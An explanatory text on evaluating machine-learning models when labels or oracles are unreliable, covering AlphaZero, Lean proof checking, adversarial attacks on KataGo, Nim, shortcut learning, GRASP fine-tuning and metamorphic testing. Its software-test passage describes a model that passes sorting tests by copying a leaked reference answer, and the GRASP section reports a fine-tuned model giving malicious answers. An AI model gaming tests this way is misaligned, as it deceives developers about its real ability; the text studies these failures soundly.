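Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It begins with random play and has no knowledge of the game beyond the rules. Training repeats four steps:

1. A neural network takes the position $s$ and returns a probability for each legal move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a value $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates the final result.
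2. The program looks ahead by running 800 simulations from the position, mostly of moves that the network rates highly. The share of simulations that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than the first.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
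4. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. If the network gives a position the value 0.6 and the player goes on to lose, the penalty is 2.56. With a forecast of −0.6, it would be 0.16. The second term brings the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search, and the third discourages large weights.

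AlphaZero's network takes as input the last eight positions and, in chess, also castling rights and repetitions. Its search uses the rules to determine which positions can follow from each move. After 44 million games of self-play, which took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. It won 28 and drew 72.

The result $z$ always records the winner correctly, but it is only a proxy label for the value of an earlier position, because a player may have lost from a winning position. These labels improve as the players do, since a player with a bad habit loses games once the opponent learns to exploit it. But a faulty rule can persist if neither side ever plays the moves that would expose it.

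### Checking a proof

Lean, the program that JURY-RL used, is a programming language and proof assistant in which mathematicians write precise definitions, statements and proofs. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Lean's main attraction is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has verified.

Every step of a Lean proof must follow from a definition, an earlier result or a rule of logic. For example, $Q$ follows from "$P$" and "$P$ implies $Q$" only if the two occurrences of $P$ match. A core program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) shows an attempt to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational. The proof writes a fraction as $a/b$ and then cites a library result to establish that $a$ and $b$ have no common factor. Lean marks this line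 as an error because it does not accept the justification as written, although the claim is true of any fraction in lowest terms and a human reader would probably let it pass.

In November 2026, Lean checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Claude's attempts at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean.

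A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same output. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

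The additional checkers were a sensible precaution, because Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantee of correctness, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions. Separate checkers could share a fault, as Weyuker's pseudo-oracles could, but this is much less likely than for two programs that estimate something unknown, because the checkers all implement the same fixed rules of logic. Checking can also take a lot of computing power. According to the Xena post, compiling a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

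Nobody had to understand the Riemann proof to establish that it was correct. A fluent but wrong argument can persuade a human rater, but style does not affect a proof checker's result.

### Two separate advantages

Go and formal proofs combine two advantages that other tasks may have separately: explicit information and a test oracle.

| | Oracle present | Oracle absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Information explicit** | Go, chess, a formal proof in Lean | An informal proof or essay judged by fallible readers |
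| **Information hidden** | Stratego, InfoChess | A medical scan |

An informal proof contains everything needed to judge whether its argument works, but readers may miss an error. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. Xena reports that three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. That error was visible in the text, just as the passages in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' reading experiment contained the answers that hurried readers missed. When the information is explicit, more time or more readers can help, and sometimes someone can translate the argument into a formal language.

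In games with hidden information, a good decision may still lose. In Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces, the same visible board may call for different moves depending on what the opponent's pieces are. The pieces can be arranged in more than $10^{33}$ ways, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). Players therefore have to act on probabilities. But the result of each game is still correct, so luck averages out over many games.

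Self-play can work well under these conditions. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, which reached the level of human experts without search. It learned to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. A later program, Ataraxos, combines self-play with search, and the same techniques produced the first superhuman program for Barrage Stratego, a variant with fewer pieces. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The program learned from wins and losses alone, in seven days on four graphics processors, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

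*InfoChess*, a game designed by Murphy (2026), shows more exactly what the oracle contributes. Players cannot capture pieces. They move their own to see more of the board, and at the end of each turn they assign probabilities to the squares where the opponent's king might be. They earn points equal to the probability they gave the correct square.

Suppose one player gives a 30% chance that the king is on a visible square, 60% that it is on hidden square A and 10% that it is on hidden square B. Another player agrees about the visible squares but gives 10% to A and 60% to B. Both therefore give a 70% chance that the king stays out of sight. If it does, what they see that turn gives no reason to prefer either forecast, but their scores will differ. If the king is on A, the first player gets 0.6 points and the second 0.1.

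Murphy points out that an agent trained only on what it could see would learn the right probabilities for its observations, but not necessarily for the king's position. He avoided this problem by training a network on the true positions from 10,000 games. During play, the network received only the player's limited view. A reinforcement-learning agent that used the network outperformed all the simpler agents.

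A medical scan without a reliable diagnosis is like InfoChess without the scores. Two models may fit all the recorded data equally well yet disagree about the disease, and researchers cannot generate new patient data by self-play. Sometimes a biopsy or the later course of the illness settles the diagnosis. The scan then belongs with the cases that have an oracle, though the information in the image is still incomplete.

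### Encircling a superhuman Go program

Even with both advantages, a program can learn a rule that fails badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but could not read its weights.

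Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the protected version, and it found a different weakness. As the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains, the adversary builds a small group of stones for KataGo to surround. It then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside and captures it. The attack also worked against the original KataGo:

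| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often changed its forecast only one move before it lost its ring of stones.

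The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

KataGo seems to have learned a shortcut for judging whether a group of stones is safe. The shortcut works in ordinary games but not for rings, and nobody has established exactly what it is. Self-play could have produced positions with rings, but two copies of the same program had little to gain from playing into them. People had used KataGo since 2019, and the games had all been scored correctly under the rules, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

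### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. Soon, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different encirclement and won 47% of games against a version that searched 4,096 positions per move.

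Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the second, they alternately trained KataGo and an adversary to beat each other for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the vulnerability. The table shows how new adversaries performed against each defended program when it searched 65,536 positions per move.

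| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on encirclement positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against changing adversaries | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries still won by encirclement, with differences in the size of the ring or the stones inside it that hardly matter to a human defender. The transformer also failed, so the convolutional design is probably not the cause, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may stop exploring.

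After the nine rounds, the defended KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. Another new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Defending against a known attack was fairly easy, but the protection did not extend to new versions of it.

The rules of Go determine who wins each game, so an adversary could learn from millions of games and find KataGo's weakness without the researchers having to guess it in advance.

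### Nim, where everything is visible

The ring attack depended on unusual positions, but self-play can also fail at a much simpler game. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation identifies the winning moves in any position. Write each heap's size in binary and count the ones in each column:

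| Heap size | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Number of ones** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A player who leaves an even number in every column can always win. Here the first and last columns are odd, and removing the whole heap of nine makes both even.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. They could calculate which player was winning in every position, so they could measure how often the network got this right.

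| Heaps at the start | Possible positions | Accuracy in identifying the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% (chance) |

With seven heaps, the network's choice of moves was also barely better than random. The search could not make up for this, and after more than four million simulations from the opening position it had not identified any of the three winning moves.

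Even with five heaps, the program seemed to have memorised common positions. In the opening position above, it gave the correct move a probability of 97.9%. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move was to take seven from the last heap, but the network gave taking eight a probability of 97.4%.

Two controls suggest that the calculation was the obstacle. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored each five-heap position separately. The table chose the right move about twice as often as the network had, but it was no better at identifying the winner. In the other, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and did best by removing one counter at a time. The network learned this version within ten rounds of training, with the same starting heaps and input format.

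Zhou and Riis explain that part of a Nim position gives no indication of who is winning, because a single hidden heap can change whether a column of binary digits has an odd or even number of 1s. In Go, part of the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead, so a network can start with a rough rule and improve it. Nim offers almost no such rule. The experiments used one type of network on a small scale, and Zhou and Riis do not claim that self-play can never master Nim.

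How the information is presented also matters. *NIM*, an online demonstration hosted by Queen Mary University of London, reports that a network given only the current board stays near chance, while one also given the previous position can learn. The previous position does not affect which moves win. But if all its columns were even, the opponent's move made odd only the columns in which one heap changed, so the network can compute the reply from that heap's old and new sizes.

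Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who can win from the usual starting position, from an expert, who finds the best move in any position. Self-play mainly rewards the champion's skill. Their Nim programs' ratings against earlier versions generally rose during training, although progress with seven heaps eventually stalled. Without the exact solution to Nim, a researcher relying on those ratings could have missed that the seven-heap network was guessing.

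### The question put to the oracle

An oracle's verdict can also be correct but answer the wrong question. KataGo's early passes against an adversary are a mild example. Human players would normally agree to remove stranded enemy stones before scoring, but the computer rules count the board as it stands. The adversary therefore won under those rules, although most Go players would have considered its position lost.

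In Lean, the danger is that the theorem is misstated. Xena gives a plausible-looking but false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3, but the Lean code allows any natural number, which in Lean includes zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the statement as well formed but will not accept a proof of it.

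Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the theorem's conditions can never all hold at once, it applies to no cases, and Lean will correctly accept a trivial proof.

Checking the statement can be a large task. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because Mathlib already contained a vetted version.

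A correct formal theorem may also be weaker than the one in the accompanying paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have thought that it proved the conjecture.

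Software tests can have the same weakness. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing programs that sort long lists quickly. The test software first sorts each list to produce a reference answer, which it leaves in memory. A program that finds and copies this answer will pass every test very quickly, and its output will be correct. This is leakage, because the program will have no answer to copy outside the test. The developer can prevent it by running the program in a separate process before computing the reference answer, but must first realise that the program could access the answer.

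## Why unreliable labels make shortcuts harder to find

The rules of Go decide every game correctly, so a program that relies on a shortcut starts losing once an opponent finds the weakness. Labels from a fallible source don't provide this check. If the same feature influences both the labeller and the model, a model that uses the shortcut can score higher on a test with those labels than one that uses the correct rule.

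### A test that prefers the shortcut

Suppose that someone labels scans as "ill" or "healthy". A nuisance feature, say whether the scan came from a portable machine, matches the truth in 70% of cases. On a random 60% of the scans the labeller simply goes by the machine, and on the rest records the truth. A hospital uses these labels to test two models. One is always right. The other has learned the shortcut and calls a patient ill whenever the machine was portable. Out of 1,000 scans, the labels match the two models' answers as follows:

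| | Scans | Labels matching the correct model | Labels matching the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine agrees with the truth | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Machine conflicts with the truth | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| All scans | 1,000 | 820 | 880 |

The correct model scores 82% and the shortcut 88%, although their true accuracies are 100% and 70%.

More generally, let $m$ be the share of cases in which the nuisance feature matches the truth, and $c$ the share in which the labeller copies it. The scores are then

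$$\text{correct rule} = 1 - c(1-m) \qquad \text{shortcut} = 1 - (1-c)(1-m)$$

The shortcut scores higher than the truth whenever $c$ is above one half, for any value of $m$, unless the feature always matches the truth. Even if the machine had nothing to do with the illness and matched the truth only half the time, the shortcut would score 80% and a perfect detector of the illness would score 70%. Training on these labels also favors the shortcut, because the label follows the machine in 60% of the cases where the machine and the illness conflict. A learner that could detect the illness perfectly would therefore still make fewer training errors by relying on the machine instead.

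Collecting more labels of this kind would make the hospital more confident in the wrong choice. With 100 labels, the correct model would still score higher about one time in eight, by luck. With 1,000, it would almost never do so. Hiring more labellers does not help either. If five people label every scan, each independently copying the machine 60% of the time, their majority vote follows the machine on 68% of the conflicting scans. The correct model then scores 79.5% and the shortcut 90.5%.

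A few reliable labels would help much more if they were for scans on which the models disagree. Suppose biopsies settle five such cases and the same model is right in all five. If the models were equally good on these scans, that would happen only one time in 16. Getting five disagreements from randomly chosen scans would take about 17 biopsies, because the models agree on 70% of scans.

This requires both models to compare. If every available model has learned to rely on the machine, they will not disagree, and the hospital needs another way to choose cases. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) describes DeepGini, a method that prioritises inputs for which a network assigns similar probabilities to every class. This saves labelling effort when the network's errors are mostly on inputs it is uncertain about. But a model that has learned a strong shortcut may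 be confidently wrong, and DeepGini would rank those cases last.

### Coloured MNIST

Random labelling errors can have a similar effect if something in the input tracks them. Arjovsky and colleagues built a well-known example, Coloured MNIST, from a standard collection of handwritten digits:

1. They put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other.
2. They flipped a random 25% of the labels.
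3. They coloured each picture red or green to match its label, including the flipped ones, but with exceptions. The exceptions made up 20% of one part of the training data, 10% of another part, and 90% of the test data.

When the two parts of the training data are the same size, the digit's shape predicts 75% of the labels and its colour predicts 85%. Before the labels are flipped, shape predicts the class every time, but colour does so only 67.5% of the time. An ordinary network relied on colour and scored 87.4% on the training data but 17.1% on the test data, where colour usually indicates the wrong class. A network given greyscale images scored about 73% on both.

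Without the flips, shape would have predicted every label, and colour would have been less accurate. Real data can have this structure when the label influences the feature. For instance, doctors treat patients for the recorded diagnosis even when it is wrong, so the treatment may predict the recorded diagnosis better than the illness does. Label errors unrelated to the nuisance feature are less harmful. If a random 20% of the labels in the scan example were wrong, and the labeller never looked at the machine, the correct model would score 80% and the shortcut 62%.

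However, a flexible network can also memorise random errors in the labels, which causes a different problem. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks on versions of Coloured MNIST until they fitted every training label, then tested them on pictures with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and class. Networks that did better on data like the training data also did better on the new pictures when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on them when many were wrong.

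Sanyal and colleagues studied more than 400 models trained on satellite images, where the region predicted the label. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate elsewhere, but only when the labels were noisy and the models had memorised them. With clean labels, or when training stopped before memorisation, models that did better on familiar data also did better elsewhere. In a simpler simulation, larger training sets always raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on new data if some labels were wrong. Sanyal and colleagues explain that a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and the model relies on more irrelevant features to fit them.

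### One dataset, two possible truths

Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimisation, is designed to find the dependable feature automatically by looking for features that have the same relation to the label in every part of the training data. It scored 66.9% on the Coloured MNIST test data, not far below the 75% that shape alone can reach. But it requires a record of which part each picture belongs to.

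*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that without such a record or some further assumption, the task is impossible in general. It gives an example in which two different worlds produce the same data. Each world has two environments of equal size, which are sets of data collected under different conditions. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

| | World where shape is dependable | World where colour is dependable |
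|---|---|---|
| Shape, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape, environment 2 | 75% | 70% |
| Colour, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour, environment 2 | 90% | 85% |

Comparing separate environments reveals which feature matches the label at a constant rate. Once they are pooled, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% in both worlds. The combinations also occur at the same rates in both. For example, both features match the label in 63.75% of cases, and neither does in 3.75%. No algorithm can tell from the pooled data which world it came from, however much data there is. Colour is a shortcut for recognising digits but might be the right feature for judging whether fruit is ripe.

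Lin and colleagues turned both worlds into picture datasets and reversed the undependable feature in the test data. These are the test accuracies:

| Method | Uses environment labels | Shape dependable | Colour dependable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which infers the environments | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

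EIIL assumes that the feature an ordinary model relies on most is the shortcut. This is true in Coloured MNIST (the "shape dependable" column) but false in the other dataset, so the Coloured MNIST results alone could wrongly suggest that EIIL had solved the problem. Just Train Twice, one of the Waterbirds repairs, makes a similar assumption when it gives more weight to the examples a first model got wrong.

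Even when the assumption is roughly right, a method that relies on it may correct for only one shortcut. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, analyse data with two independent shortcuts, such as an object's background and its colour. Methods like EIIL split examples into those where the biased model's rule works and those where it fails. This exposes the stronger shortcut, but the weaker one can predict the label equally well in both groups. It then looks reliable, and the repaired model keeps using it.

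Lin and colleagues' remedy uses extra information, such as the time or place of each recording. It searches for the way of dividing the data by this information that makes the model's features look most unstable, then penalises the model for relying on the unstable ones. This information is often easy to collect and doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it must be related to whatever made the shortcut vary.

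### An assumption about fine-tuning

A 2026 method for language models has unusually clear assumptions. Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. If the examples share an incidental property, the model may adopt it everywhere. In a well-known case, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, trace the wider misbehaviour to how the insecure-code dataset was made. Its creators had asked another model to hide the security flaws as a malicious programmer would, so every example reflected that persona as well as the task. When the creators presented the same code as teaching material, the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

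The method, GRASP, tries to find the persona without labels:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record the change in each weight matrix.
2. Find the single direction that accounts for the largest part of each change. Two vectors of length 1, $u$ and $v$, describe it.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again, this time removing the part of every update $g$ that lies along this direction:

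$$g' = g - \langle g,\, uv^{\top}\rangle\, uv^{\top}$$

Nothing in the data marks this direction as spurious. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues infer it from three assumptions. The spurious factor pushes the weights the same way in every example, while the task is varied enough to push them in many directions. The spurious factor also surprises the original model so much that its push is far stronger than the task's average push. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the spurious push, $\mu$ that of the task, and $r$ the number of directions over which the task spreads. The match between the direction found and the true one, where 1 is perfect, is then at least

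$$1 - \frac{2\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{r}} - (\text{a term that shrinks as the dataset grows})$$

If the spurious push is ten times as strong as the task's and the task spreads over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.96 with enough data. If the two pushes are equally strong and the task spreads over four directions, the formula gives a lower bound of zero, which guarantees nothing however much data there is.

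GRASP worked well in the experiments. After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, 59.1% of a model's answers to general questions were misaligned, or 4.0% excluding incoherent answers. With GRASP, both figures fell to zero, while performance on the coding task dropped only from 93.9% to 92.3%. Another test used financial advice from Reddit as training data, with 70% of it from right-leaning posts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose only to 0.397.

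The researchers chose these datasets because the assumptions plausibly held, and they already knew which side effects to measure. A developer might also fine-tune a model to give it a consistent tone. The tone would push the weights the same way in every example, as the malicious persona did, so GRASP might remove the tone the developer wanted. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the directions and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove them.

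### Accuracy on the line

A hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic model may have no reliable labels of its own for comparing the candidates. There is good evidence that the model with the best score where it was developed is often the best choice elsewhere too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. For 1,060 models trained on a set of small everyday photographs, accuracy on the original test set explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected one, after a standard rescaling. The models usually scored lower on the new data, but they stayed in nearly the same order.

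Tissue samples from a new hospital were an exception. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the hospitals used in training scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on samples from the new one.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels for that data. It measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on familiar data and on new data. If these two rates of agreement fall on a straight line when plotted against each other, accuracy should fall on the same line, so a model's accuracy on new data can be estimated from its accuracy on familiar data. But models may agree because they share a shortcut. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the method worked almost perfectly without spurious correlations. When they were present, agreement was higher than accuracy, so an estimate based on agreement would tend to be too high.

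Accuracy on the line has also encouraged the view that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, since a model that gained accuracy from a shortcut should do worse elsewhere. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the averages conceal them. Their procedure, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of trained models and a record of which new examples each one gets right. It then searches for a subset $s$ of a given size that minimises

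$$\text{corr}\big(\text{accuracy on familiar data},\ \text{accuracy on } s\big)$$

where the correlation is across models. A negative value means that models with better scores on familiar data tend to do worse on the subset. The researchers used some of the models to find each subset and others to test it. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Task | New examples | Largest such subset |
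|---|---|---|
| Detecting any abnormality in chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Detecting toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Detecting tumours in tissue from one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Identifying animals at a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Recognising objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the new images and −0.60 in the subset. Models that did better overall tended to do worse on patients with an enlarged central chest region or certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Jarvis (2026), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. This claim goes somewhat further than the correlations, which describe a tendency across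 many models.

Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the result held for models not used in the search, which is evidence that the search did not find bad subsets merely by chance. Wrong labels are a more serious alternative explanation. When an X-ray is mislabelled, a better model is more likely to be marked wrong, so the search could collect labelling errors instead of shortcuts. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the correlation was near zero on the examples most models got wrong. This is evidence against uniform random errors, but not against errors that follow a pattern.

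Another of their results makes the label explanation less likely. General models of images and text, which were not trained on the familiar data, showed a correlation of 0.94 on the X-ray subset. If the labels there were mostly wrong, the better general models should have done worse too. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this does not show the models are free of shortcuts, because they may have seen both sets of images before, or neither.

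The hospital in the example cannot use OODSelect directly, because the method needs correct labels from the new setting. But OODSelect shows that a high average score elsewhere is a weak reason to choose a model for a particular kind of patient. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) challenges the same reliance on outside test sets for question-answering models.

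### Checks that need no full answer key

Several checks need much less than a correct label for every case. In the table, a pass means the check gave no sign of the shortcut.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What a failure establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Negative control: remove the real signal and test for success | The clues that remain cannot produce a high score with this method | They can, although the original model may not have used them |
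| Metamorphic relation: change the input in a way that has a known effect on the answer | The model responds properly to this change on the inputs tried | At least one answer is wrong, if the relation really holds |
| Randomised collection: make the suspected variable independent of the label | A score above chance has some other source | A score at chance means that the method found no usable signal, though one may exist |
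| Annotation: record a missing variable and compare groups | Performance varies little with that variable | The model does badly on a group that someone can now name |
| Explanation method: show what influenced a prediction | Very little, unless someone already suspected the right feature | There is a suspicion to test in another way |

A negative control has to leave the suspected shortcut in place. In the cancer study, the all-zero control did this, but shuffling the labels did not.

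Randomisation gives the strongest guarantee because it does not require researchers to describe the nuisance variable, as in the EEG trials. But it protects only against what the experimenter randomises, and researchers cannot assign illnesses to hospitals at random. Balancing the patients across hospitals breaks the link between illness and hospital, but not the links between illness and variables that nobody has thought of.

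Annotating a possible shortcut can help even when the labels remain unreliable. In the scan example, someone who cannot diagnose the illness can still record which machine produced each scan. The label matches the machine on 880 scans and conflicts with it on 120. The correct model agrees with 80% of the labels in the first group and all of them in the second, while the shortcut agrees with all of the labels in the first group and none in the second. Worst-group accuracy, which group DRO tries to improve, is therefore 80% for the correct model and 0% for the shortcut, even though the shortcut has higher average accuracy on the same labels.

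This works so well because the labeller makes mistakes only by copying the machine, so all 120 exceptions have correct labels. Random mistakes would accumulate in that small group and lower the correct model's score, as they would with mislabelled waterbirds. The method also requires someone to think of recording the machine.

### Metamorphic testing

*Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a report that the computer scientists Chen, Cheung and Yiu first issued in 1998, proposes a way to test software when nobody knows the right output. The tester specifies how outputs should be related when inputs are related:

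$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_{\text{out}}\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

A program that squares numbers should give the same result for $x$ and $-x$. If the results differ, the program has a fault, even if the tester cannot work out either square. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, notes that a tester can write such a relation once and apply it to millions of inputs without labelling any of them.

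*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations for language tasks and used 36 of them in about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. One relation is that a paraphrase should not change the answer. GPT-4 violated it when judging whether one sentence followed from another, answering "neutral" for the original pair and "entailment" for a paraphrase. At least one answer had to be wrong, but the test does not show which.

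On average, the models failed 18% of the metamorphic tests. When the researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand, only about 60% were real faults. In the others, the paraphrase might have changed the meaning, or two differently worded answers might both have been acceptable. Tests with correct labels found more faults, although the metamorphic tests caught some that the labelled tests missed.

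A relation can expose a shortcut only if it changes either the shortcut feature or the correct answer without changing the other. The shortcut model in the scan example would pass any test that rotated the image or adjusted its brightness, because it would still recognise the machine. A test that altered the traces of the machine but not the patient's anatomy would expose the shortcut, but the tester would have to know what those traces were. A model that gives the same answer to every input passes every test that requires the answer to stay the same, so testers also need relations that require the answer to change, such as when "not" is added to a sentence. Marijan and Gotlieb note that writing suitable relations is laborious when there are many kinds of input.

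Consistency checks on language models have the same limitation, since a model may repeat a false association consistently and confidently. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varies the strength of spurious correlations and argues that they undermine methods for detecting false statements, including methods based on confidence, consistency and internal probes.

### Explanations and unknown shortcuts

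Explanation methods might get round this problem by revealing a shortcut that nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by adding a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to images of a single class. The images were hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on the signal only if adding it to images from other classes switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained normal models, whose predictions switched less than 10% of the time.

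They examined heatmaps of influential pixels, scores for concepts that the user names, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. When they knew the signal and supplied images that contained it, the heatmaps and concept scores could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When they used only images without the signal, as someone unaware of it might, no method could reliably distinguish the faulty models from the normal ones. Even this test was easier than the task in practice, because a hospital with one faulty model has no normal version to compare it with. Heatmaps also gave false alarms by highlighting the signal in models that did not rely on it.

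The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge from explanations whether a dog classifier was fit for use. They warned only one group about possible spurious signals. None of the explanation methods helped the unwarned group recognise the faulty models. Only the concept scores helped the warned group, and only when the signals were visible.

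*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure for comparing different types of explanation and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Even if an explanation contains evidence of a shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues' study gives reason to doubt that people would notice it.

An explanation can still help researchers decide what to test next. For DeGrave and colleagues, heatmaps suggested swapping the text markers between two patients' COVID-19 X-rays, a test that required no new diagnosis for either patient.
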